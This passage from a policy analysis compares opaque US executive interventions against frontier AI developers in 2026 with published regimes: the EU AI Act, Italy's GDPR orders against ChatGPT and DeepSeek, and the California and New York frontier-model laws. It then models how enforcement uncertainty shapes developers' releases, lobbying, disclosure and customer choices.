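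Most of the commitments would be easy to keep, and a company could do very little and still truthfully report that it had met every deadline. The company sets its own minimum standards. It has to hire an auditor by December 31, but Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The board committee only has to "aim" to meet.

The Accord nonetheless avoids several faults of the two requests. Anyone can read it, and the same dates apply to all six companies, which knew them in advance. On those points it is the least arbitrary of the three cases, though it may do little for safety.

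The risk of arbitrary treatment comes from what officials might do if a company disappoints them. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the task force, and one of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic. The task force cannot fine a company for choosing a weak auditor, but its members belong to an administration that awards contracts and imposes export controls. Lutnick backed Anthropic's June commitments with the threat of a new order, but nobody has reported a similar link between the Accord and any legal power.

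The companies also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the Accord only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility for safety. If Congress legislates, courts can enforce the duties, and a company accused of breaking them can defend itself.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

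The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now has a de facto licensing system for frontier models. It accepts that no single step created this system, but officials have written a secret framework for reviewing models, helped choose early users, and influenced the date of GPT-5.6's public release. The Center thinks the order against Anthropic is the threat behind these steps. It says OpenAI agreed to the June request knowing what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

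The White House's denial rests on Executive Order 14409, which rules out mandatory licensing under its review provisions. This answers only part of the argument, because de facto licensing means that developers act as if they need permission even though no law requires it. A developer can therefore be right to think that releasing a model without permission would be dangerous, even when an official is right about the law.

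The best evidence against the Center would be a developer that refused a request and was not penalized. For example, a developer might tell officials that it would not delay a powerful closed model, release it on the planned day to customers of its own choosing, and then keep its government contracts and face no new export controls. Other developers would learn that they could refuse too. One case would not be enough to be sure, since officials might tolerate a refusal from a company they liked, but several would.

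The known refusal suggests the opposite, since Lutnick's order came on the same day that Anthropic reportedly declined to withdraw Fable 5. But the case is an imperfect test because the model was already on sale, which made the order closer to a product recall than to a licensing decision. The launch provides little evidence, because sources close to Anthropic differed on whether officials had approved it or simply not objected.

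The cryptography request could provide a better test if the details ever emerge. If OpenAI and Anthropic refused to pause, they have suffered no visible penalty. According to VandeHei, the White House even shared their joint statement on X, along with one in which Clayton praised the companies' cooperation with the government. If they paused, officials gained influence over research as well as releases without issuing an order for either.

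VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". This would greatly strengthen the case for calling the arrangement licensing. He is not hostile to it, and calls the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking". But he does not name the models or say which powers officials used. He may be counting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and "rejected" could mean only that an agency chose not to use a model itself. If officials did stop other developers from releasing finished models, the White House's statement that release decisions rest entirely with the companies would be false.

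The timing of a release can also provide some evidence of whether a developer is taking advice or seeking permission. A developer that fixes a flaw because government testers found it is taking advice, but one that has finished the tests and fixes and still waits for an official to call is acting as if it needs permission. OpenAI announced its launch date on the same day a source described the green light, which suggests it was waiting for one. But the announcement also followed further testing and meetings, so OpenAI may have been waiting for the results. Records of what officials told the company on 7 July would help to settle this.

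On the evidence so far, the release of GPT-5.6 fits the definition of de facto licensing. OpenAI wanted a general release, but limited the release at the government's request and reportedly gave access only to customers whom officials had cleared. One release does not establish a system, but CNBC's report suggests that the selection of early users continued afterward.

For a developer, an informal system of this kind is in some ways worse than a real licence. A drug company with a licence has a written decision that the regulator can normally revoke only through a legal procedure. If the White House is right that it granted no permission in July, OpenAI has no such protection against officials who later decide that GPT-5.6 should not be on the market. OpenAI can, however, refuse a request without breaking the law, which a drug company cannot do.

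## Restrictions under published law: the European Union, Italy and US states

The European Union, California and New York have published laws on frontier models that specify which models are covered, what developers must do and how large fines can be. The White House has not published its review framework, so a company outside its briefings could learn none of this from the framework. But officials enforcing a published law can still surprise a company that has read it. Italy's data-protection authority, for example, issued an order against one chatbot two days after first asking about it.

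### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. It regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and adds duties for any that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that could spread across the EU because of a model's most advanced abilities. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. About 2,900 H200 chips could perform that many operations in 100 days.

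A developer can calculate before training whether its model will exceed the threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters would exceed it if trained on 10 trillion tokens (1.2 × 10²⁵ operations) but not on 8 trillion (9.6 × 10²⁴). The developer has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is unusually harmless for its size, but the Commission can reject the argument.

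Article 55 then requires the developer to do four things:

- test the model, including by attacking it to find its flaws
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and hacking

These duties are broad, and a voluntary code of practice supplies much of the detail. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. A developer that does not sign has to find another way to show that it complies.

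The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, get access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing to hand over information.

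The Commission therefore has an explicit power to recall a model, which the US Commerce Department lacked when it used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Act sets few conditions on when the Commission may use this power. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but under Article 93 a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

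The developer's protection comes mostly from procedure. Article 94 applies rules from EU product-safety law, under which officials must state the exact grounds for a decision, explain how to challenge it and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond beforehand. In an urgent case, they may act immediately and hear the company afterwards. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it reply. The developer can also ask the EU's courts in Luxembourg to annul a decision, and the judges may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. An urgent European order could take a model offline as quickly as Howard Lutnick's letter did, but the company would receive written reasons and could contest them in court.

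### Where the Commission keeps discretion

The Commission may also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if its abilities or its impact match those of models above the threshold. An annex lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality of the training data, benchmark scores and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But the annex doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so the developer of the 9.6 × 10²⁴ model in the example could tell that designation was possible, but not whether it was likely. After designation, the developer would have to wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

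This discretion is well justified, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so more capable models gradually fall below any fixed threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold. The National Security Agency's classified benchmark addresses the same problem, but European developers can at least read the criteria, and the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it covers.

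Much of the supervision happens in private. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice. It held them throughout the first year and expects to intensify them, and to use its formal powers if the dialogues fail. Outsiders cannot check whether two developers received the same advice, and the same is true of the White House's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic. However, a European developer that thinks the advice is wrong can wait for a formal decision and challenge that decision.

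Written rules also change. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a regulation amending the Act was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the regulation widened the AI Office's enforcement role and postponed the duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2027 and 2028. Many of those duties had been due on 2 August, so companies got the final text nine days before the original deadline, and those that had paid to comply on time were worse off than those that had counted on a delay.

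The American AI Diffusion Rule ended just as close to its deadline. But the Commission had proposed the European delay publicly in November 2025, and companies could follow it through the legislature. They also knew that the old deadline applied until the new law replaced it, while American exporters had no such certainty.

From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission had already opened an investigation into X in January, under the Digital Services Act, over such images produced by its Grok tool. The Commission can therefore act against AI developers under laws other than the AI Act.

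### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy restricted two chatbots under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018 and does not mention language models. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company blocked Italian users. The president had used an urgency procedure to act alone, and the authority's board ratified the order on 8 April.

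*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) summarises the order's reasons: OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate information about them and did not check users' ages.

OpenAI could have predicted some of this, since the GDPR plainly requires a privacy notice. The complaint about training was harder to foresee, because European regulators had not agreed on the legal basis a developer needs to train a model on personal data from the web. They adopted their first joint opinion on the subject in December 2024, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The complaint about accuracy was more troubling, because every language model sometimes makes false statements about people, and no developer could have obeyed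 the rule if the Garante had applied it literally.

The Garante did not insist on that. After a video meeting with OpenAI's managers, it set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), and OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get ChatGPT back online. These seven included a privacy notice, a tool for objecting to the use of one's data in training, and an age check. OpenAI also had to let people correct false information about themselves, or have their data erased if a correction was technically impossible. The other two conditions, a plan for stricter age verification and a publicity campaign, had later deadlines. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, and the German broadcaster DW found that the new privacy options also appeared to users in Germany.

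ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, longer than Fable 5 was offline, so a published law did not lead to a faster resolution. But from 11 April, OpenAI and every other company planning to launch a chatbot in Italy knew exactly what they had to do. Anthropic's commitments to the Commerce Department, by contrast, became public only when the order against it ended.

The Garante was even quicker with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular in January 2025. After a consumer group complained, the Garante asked DeepSeek on 28 January what data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. The company had 20 days to reply, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian stores and was not subject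 to the GDPR.

On 30 January the Garante found that registered users in Italy could still reach the chatbot through its website, and it barred DeepSeek with immediate effect from processing their data. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) cites the specific articles that DeepSeek had broken. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English and did not explain the legal basis for each use of data, the company stored data in China without the required safeguards, and it had appointed no representative in the EU. The order shows signs of haste. It dates the privacy policy to December 2025, ten months after the order, and calls the restriction "definitive" while the investigation was still under way.

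Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek received no list of conditions for its return. This is probably largely because OpenAI offered to cooperate within days, while DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it. Anthropic's attitude also seems to have mattered in June 2026. In Italy, however, the duty to cooperate is published in Article 31 of the GDPR, so DeepSeek could have known that it risked breaking the law.

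It is unclear whether the ban is still in force. The Cross-Border Data Forum described it as continuing in March 2026, but ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations* says DeepSeek got its service reinstated by making commitments on data protection. Italy's competition and consumer authority ended a separate investigation in January 2026 after DeepSeek agreed to warn users in Italian that the chatbot may produce false information (The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026)). This agreement suggests that people in Italy could use the chatbot, but it does not show that the Garante had lifted its order.

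### What happened to the fine on OpenAI

The Garante kept investigating OpenAI after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company guaranteed the full amount. A year later the court annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

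The court decided that the Garante was the wrong authority. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with the lead regulator in that country. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, and it had sent Ireland its files on the continuing ones. The court rejected this distinction because it had no legal basis and would require a judge to examine the breach before knowing which regulator could investigate it. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) notes that the other national authorities had already handed their files to Ireland.

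The rule is clear, but it may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at ChatGPT's launch. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, rightly argues that the court explained only why the Garante lost the case, not how Ireland could gain power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If Ireland cannot, DeepSeek could defeat every pending European fine by opening an office in one member state a month before the fines are imposed. ADVANT Nctm assumes that Ireland will take up the OpenAI case, but no court has tested whether it can.

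A sceptic could use these cases to argue that written law does little to make enforcement predictable. The GDPR was drafted before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, the first order came without warning, and the fine collapsed three years after the events it punished. European regulators also use informal pressure. In June 2024 Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on European users' public posts. The pause lasted almost a year, far longer than the limited preview of GPT-5.6.

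Those criticisms are fair, but the published law made a large difference after each order. Both Italian orders named the provisions they relied on and told the company where to appeal and by when. OpenAI appealed against the fine and won. No judge ruled on the American order against Fable 5. When Ireland's regulator wanted to stop X from training Grok on European users' posts in August 2024, it had to apply to a court. Even when a vague law is applied abruptly, a company that can see the grounds can dispute them, and its rivals can learn from the outcome.

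### California and New York

American states wrote their own rules for frontier developers while the federal government had none. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it to resemble California's law. The table compares the terms she announced with California's and the EU's.

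| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers, on tests close to California's |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks and secure the model | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model | Publish safety protocols; come under a new state oversight office |
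| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Explicit power to recall a model | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 is easier to predict than the EU Act because it requires less. A large developer writes its own framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, and California's Attorney General can sue if the company fails to publish it, violates it or makes a materially false statement about those risks. The state does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The statute also sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

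This approach gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that promises only to "consider" a particular test result can almost never break its framework, unlike one that commits to delaying any model with that result. Letting developers set the standard helps make the law predictable, but it may also mean the law does less for safety than its text suggests.

New York's original bill shows that a published rule can still be hard to follow. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would have learned what "unreasonable" meant only when a court decided a case. The negotiated version relies on disclosure instead, which is clearer but much weaker.

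### The federal order against state AI laws

Three weeks before SB 53 took effect, Trump signed the December 2025 order on a national AI policy framework, which aimed to remove state laws that his administration considered too burdensome. A President cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Congress had already declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill.

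The order therefore worked indirectly. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to identify the "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for two federal regulators to consider national standards that might override state rules.

A developer could not tell from the order which state laws would survive. An earlier draft, which leaked in November, had criticised SB 53, but the signed order named only Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. SB 53 still bound every company it covered, because a state law remains in force until a court blocks it or a valid federal law displaces it. A developer that ignored SB 53 in the hope of a successful federal lawsuit would have risked $1 million per violation.

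A free-speech challenge to SB 53 has better prospects than one based on the order's suggestion that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. On commerce, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The free-speech challenge is stronger because SB 53 makes companies publish statements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech. California could reply that a safety framework describes how a company manages a dangerous product, which is less contentious than defining hate speech.

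The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026. In March the White House asked Congress to override state laws that burden AI development, and federal bills on frontier models could settle whether those laws are overridden. In April the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's discrimination law, and in May Colorado's legislature replaced that law with a narrower one. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason, since Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025 after complaints from businesses.

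In New York, by contrast, Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after Trump's order. New York developers had to prepare for a law that the federal government might challenge, and companies in Colorado had spent two years preparing for one that legislators then replaced. Companies in both states could at least read the law in force and follow attempts to change it.

SB 53 could reduce the conflict by allowing California to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. But state officials need a federal text to compare with their own, and the White House withheld its August framework.

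## How unpredictable enforcement changes what developers do

A secret rule would burden developers more than a published one, even if both stopped the same AI models, because developers would also take precautions over models that the secret rule does not cover. The size of this extra burden depends on how large the risk is and how expensive it is to avoid.

### The cost of not knowing the rule

Suppose a developer has finished a model, and launching it now is worth 100 to the company. There is a 20% chance that officials will object and order the model off the market, which would cost the company 60, so launching now is worth 88 on average (100 − 0.2 × 60). Consulting officials before the launch would remove that risk but cause a delay that costs 10, leaving 90. The company therefore consults them about every such model, including the four in five that officials would have left alone.

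If the government published its rule, the company could check whether the rule covered a model. It would consult officials only about the covered models and launch the others straight away.

| What the company does | Models officials object to (20%) | All other models (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches without asking | 40 | 100 | 88 |
| Consults about every model | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Follows a published rule | 90 | 100 | 98 |

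With no restrictions, the company's average would be 100. The restriction itself therefore lowers the average by 2, and not knowing what the restriction covers lowers it by another 8.

The break-even probability is one in six, because a one-in-six chance of losing 60 costs 10 on average, the same as consulting. Below that, the company launches without asking. If the risk were 10%, for example, launching would be worth 94 on average and a published rule would raise that to 99, so uncertainty would cost 5. Officials would be worse off too, since every model they object to would reach the public before they saw it. The cost of uncertainty peaks at about 8.3 at the break-even probability and falls towards zero as an order becomes certain, because the company would already know that officials will object.

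These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The company knows that the risk is 20%.
- It cares only about the average result. A company that one withdrawal could ruin would pay more than 12, the expected loss, to avoid the risk.
- Consulting always costs 10 and removes the whole risk.
- The published rule is clear, costs nothing to read and catches the same models that officials would have stopped anyway.
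- Only the company's gains and losses count, not the public's.

Anthropic's experience casts doubt on whether consulting the government removes the risk of restrictions. HSF Kramer notes that the company gave the government a preview of its model before release and worked with officials to reduce the model's risks, but the Commerce Department still imposed export controls in June 2026. In the example, consulting is worthwhile only if it removes at least five-sixths of the risk of restrictions, cutting a 20% chance to about 3%. A developer that expects a smaller reduction would do better to launch without consulting.

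A developer also could not have put a figure like 20% on the risk that summer. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a system of interventions in individual companies, with few published standards and little guidance on what officials expected. Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models. It suggested that the department say publicly what threat it was addressing, what would remove it, and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. Without that information, a rival could not tell whether it was in the same position as Anthropic.

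### Research on investment under uncertainty

Economists have a general explanation for why companies hold back when they cannot predict policy. Ben Bernanke argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) that a company may do better to postpone even a profitable project if it cannot undo the investment and will soon know more.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give an example in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company can spend $1,600 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now is worth $600 on average. But if the company waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the project is worth $773 on average in today's money. The company should therefore wait, even though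 building now would be profitable on average.

Unpredictable regulation can have the same effect as unpredictable prices. If officials keep an AI model off the market, its developer cannot recover what it spent on training. Nvidia similarly had to write off chips it had made for China when the export rules changed in 2025.

Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis tried to measure the effect of policy uncertainty in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016). They built an index by counting articles in ten large American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation" or "White House", and adjusting for the total number of articles. To check the index, people read about 12,000 of the articles. The economists estimated that a rise in the index as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 foreshadowed falls of about 6% in investment, 1.1%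 in industrial production and 0.35% in employment. Using data on individual companies, they also linked higher uncertainty to lower investment in sectors that depend heavily on government policy, such as defence and health care.

The effect probably runs in the same direction for frontier AI, but its size may differ. Bad economic news can both raise uncertainty and reduce investment, so the estimates do not prove that uncertainty caused the drop in investment. The index also tracks national arguments over matters such as taxes and budgets, whereas the orders Anthropic faced targeted a single company. The widget maker can wait a year without losing its market, but an AI developer that delays a training run may lose customers to a rival. Uncertainty may therefore affect when developers release a model, and to whom, more than whether they build it.

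Evidence on investment is limited and mixed, and none of the reports cited here measures actual spending. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) reports that, after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, the head of the trade group CCIA predicted that investors would worry about their own holdings when they saw the government penalise firms arbitrarily. Anthropic has said that its investors raised such concerns. Two weeks after the ruling, however, ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry* (2026) found venture capitalists and founders at a conference "ebullient" about the White House's hands-off approach. Many start-ups build on other companies' models, so they may not expect officials to restrict their own products.

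### Consulting early and releasing in stages

Early consultation and staged release are the best-documented responses. OpenAI said it was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company also objected to making such a process permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

It is harder to show that uncertainty caused the change. A published rule requiring a limited preview for any model with strong hacking skills would have changed OpenAI's plans in the same way. Developers also have their own reasons for caution. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April before anyone ordered it to, and both companies had been letting the government test their models since the Biden administration. The added effect of uncertainty is that developers take precautions with models no sensible rule would have covered, and outsiders rarely hear about those cases.

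The effect on releases was smaller than some contemporaries thought. In late June, Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department on technology under Biden, told Politico that there was "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale within two weeks. Khan's explanation for the confusion has held up better. He said officials who had dismissed the risks had not hired the experts they needed to judge models, which left an "opaque, almost vibes-based" system.

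### Silence on policy

Judge Rita Lin's August judgment in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contains the fullest evidence that the Pentagon dispute discouraged speech. Lin noted that the government did not contest that its measures would deter an ordinary speaker. The legal test requires no more than that on this point, so Anthropic did not have to show that anyone had actually stopped speaking.

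The evidence before Lin consisted of sworn statements and briefs from outside groups. In one brief, 38 people working in AI said that the measures would discourage "professional debate" among those best placed to see how the technology could go wrong. In another, trade associations said their members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process". These groups had not been silenced, since they were criticising the government in court. But the employees were speaking for themselves, and trade associations let their members complain without giving their names. They exist partly for that purpose, so their involvement does not show that any member was frightened.

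Politico's interviews in June provide better evidence of actual silence. A policy adviser who works with the major developers said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells". According to The Next Web, companies feared that lobbying too hard for clear rules could bring export controls or other retaliation. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) gives the same account but relies on the same Politico article, so it is not independent confirmation.

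Companies may have kept quiet for other reasons. Some were negotiating with officials and had nothing to gain from a public argument. Others may have agreed with the government. Dean Ball, a former White House official who was about to join OpenAI, called the administration's worries "100 percent legitimate," though he said it was probably overreacting. Anthropic, which had suffered the most, did speak out. It sued the Pentagon, publicly disputed the Commerce Department's order and in December joined OpenAI in defending cryptography research that the National Security Agency had reportedly asked them to pause.

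The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also make suppliers warier of negotiating and more willing to debate publicly, if they accept the majority's view of why the Pentagon acted.

### Lobbying for rules and for access

Some of the companies that were afraid to press the White House were planning to do so together. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association told Politico that the industry was preparing "a coordinated push for an actual framework", which it wanted in an executive order or a statute. Joint lobbying suits nervous companies because officials cannot easily punish one company for a position they all share.

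A company can also lobby for itself. The draft executive order that Trump had planned to sign in May claimed no mandatory powers over the industry, but Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write that it "couldn't survive a few last-minute calls". Anyone watching could conclude that calling the right person works better than submitting a written comment.

The lobbying is well documented, but companies also lobby over clear rules. Discretionary enforcement should change what they ask for, because a company that cannot rely on a rule has more to gain from a friendly official. OpenAI's appointment of Ball, who had written the White House's AI Action Plan, fits that pattern, but the company may simply have wanted someone who understood AI policy. Not all of the industry's political effort is about the current White House. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported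 in October that industry leaders were also bracing for a Congress controlled by Democrats.

### Contractors working out what the ban covered

Companies that sell to the Pentagon had to respond to Anthropic's exclusion within weeks. In her judgment, Lin treated it as undisputed that, before she blocked the broader measures on 26 March, contractors using Claude had begun reviewing how much they depended on it and many had looked for ways to drop it. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four trade groups filed in the D.C. Circuit, describes what this involved.

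Contractors had to find every use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon, both in products that contained the model and in the writing and testing of code. A contractor often cannot tell which lines Claude helped write, and cannot cleanly remove them once they are part of a larger program. A Pentagon memorandum gave contractors 180 days to certify that they had complied, but the associations said that officials were demanding action within days or weeks. In some cases, replacing Claude would take at least six months.

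Most of that expense came from the strictness of the exclusion. Even a clear ban on Claude in defence work would have forced contractors to search their code and rebuild products. The expense caused by uncertainty came mainly from Pete Hegseth's post forbidding contractors any commercial activity with Anthropic. The brief lists questions that companies could not answer, including whether the ban covered code that Claude had written for products sold to ordinary businesses, and whether a cloud company that offered Claude alongside dozens of other models could keep selling it to customers with no connection to the government.

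The associations said that their members were making "irreversible business decisions" without guidance. Bernanke analysed a similar problem, but a contractor with a Pentagon deadline could not wait for better information, as the firms in his analysis could. It had to either rebuild products that might already have been lawful or risk losing its contracts.

The brief also predicts that technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk. The forecast comes from groups whose members would benefit from easier contract terms, but it could still prove true of companies for which the Pentagon is a minor customer. A company that earns most of its revenue from defence has little choice but to accept the risk and perhaps charge more for it.

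### Checking users' nationality

Anthropic shut down both models for everyone in June because, as Hoefer notes, it could not reliably screen users by nationality. It later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data, but the change does not show that it has begun checking anyone. Anthropic had another reason to want to know who its users were, since it has accused Chinese laboratories of copying Claude.

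Nationality checks reduce the damage from an order but don't make one less likely. Suppose the developer in the invented example could keep its American customers during a ban, so that an order cost it 30 instead of 60. The break-even probability would rise from one in six to one in three. At a 20% risk, the company would no longer consult officials, because launching without asking would be worth 94. Developers that are better prepared for an order could therefore give the government less warning of new models.

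The checks also have drawbacks that the example leaves out. Users have to hand over personal documents to ask a chatbot a question, and foreign customers learn that the developer is preparing to cut them off.

### Customers who spread their work or switch to open models

When Fable 5 became unavailable overnight, businesses that relied on it had to find a substitute. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported the following week that the order was adding to concern among developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene. Security experts quoted in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* advised companies to prepare for such disruptions, for instance by combining frontier models with older and open-weight ones.

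Open-weight models are attractive when enforcement is unpredictable, because no government can recall a copy that a customer has already downloaded. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the shutdown made the founder of a music start-up see open models as an alternative. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026.

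That fall is weak evidence of a response to the order, because the order came less than three weeks before the end of the period. Price is a better explanation for most of it. Closed models were becoming more expensive to use, and the Chinese developer Zhipu released a free model, GLM-5.2, that performed nearly as well on several tests.

A later figure fits the timing better. Open-weight models' share of the text businesses processed with AI rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to an index by the data company Databricks (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). Large companies need months to change suppliers, so a delayed response to the events of June is plausible. But cheaper and better open models would produce the same rise, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were available again for most of that time.

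Meanwhile, Anthropic kept growing. Among American businesses that use the expense-management company Ramp, 34.4% paid Anthropic in April, weeks after the Pentagon exclusion, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time (Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). In July, the month after the shutdown, the share was 43.5%, up 1.1 percentage points from June (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*). Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to a Financial Times report cited in Willison's *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*.

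These figures are compatible with the growth of open models. Ramp counts a business as a customer if it pays Anthropic anything, while Databricks measures how much text each kind of model processes. A company can move its routine work to a cheap open model and still pay Anthropic for the hardest tasks. Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, says large companies no longer buy from only one AI supplier.

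Ramp's figures also cover American businesses, but the order was aimed at foreigners. A fairer test would compare how much American and foreign customers spent with Anthropic before and after 12 June. Both groups lost Fable 5 for the same period and saw the same prices, but foreign customers had more reason to fear a second ban. If foreign customers cut their spending and Americans did not, price could not easily explain the difference.

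William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, predicts in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that foreign buyers will eventually leave American suppliers altogether. He argues that earlier American controls on night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to switch and other countries to develop substitutes, even if those were worse at first. His argument is about controls that are too strict, and a permanent, clearly written ban on foreign users would drive them away faster than a confusing one that lasted 18 days. Uncertainty may also lead customers to leave even when they are allowed to stay.

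### Reluctance to disclose flaws

The June order followed Amazon's report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A developer that finds a similar flaw in its own model could decide it is safer to fix it quietly. If reporting the flaw raised the chance of a withdrawal order by ten percentage points, and an order meant a loss of 60 as in the example, reporting would add 6 to the developer's expected loss. Outside researchers might also hesitate to report flaws if they depended on the model or on good relations with its developer.

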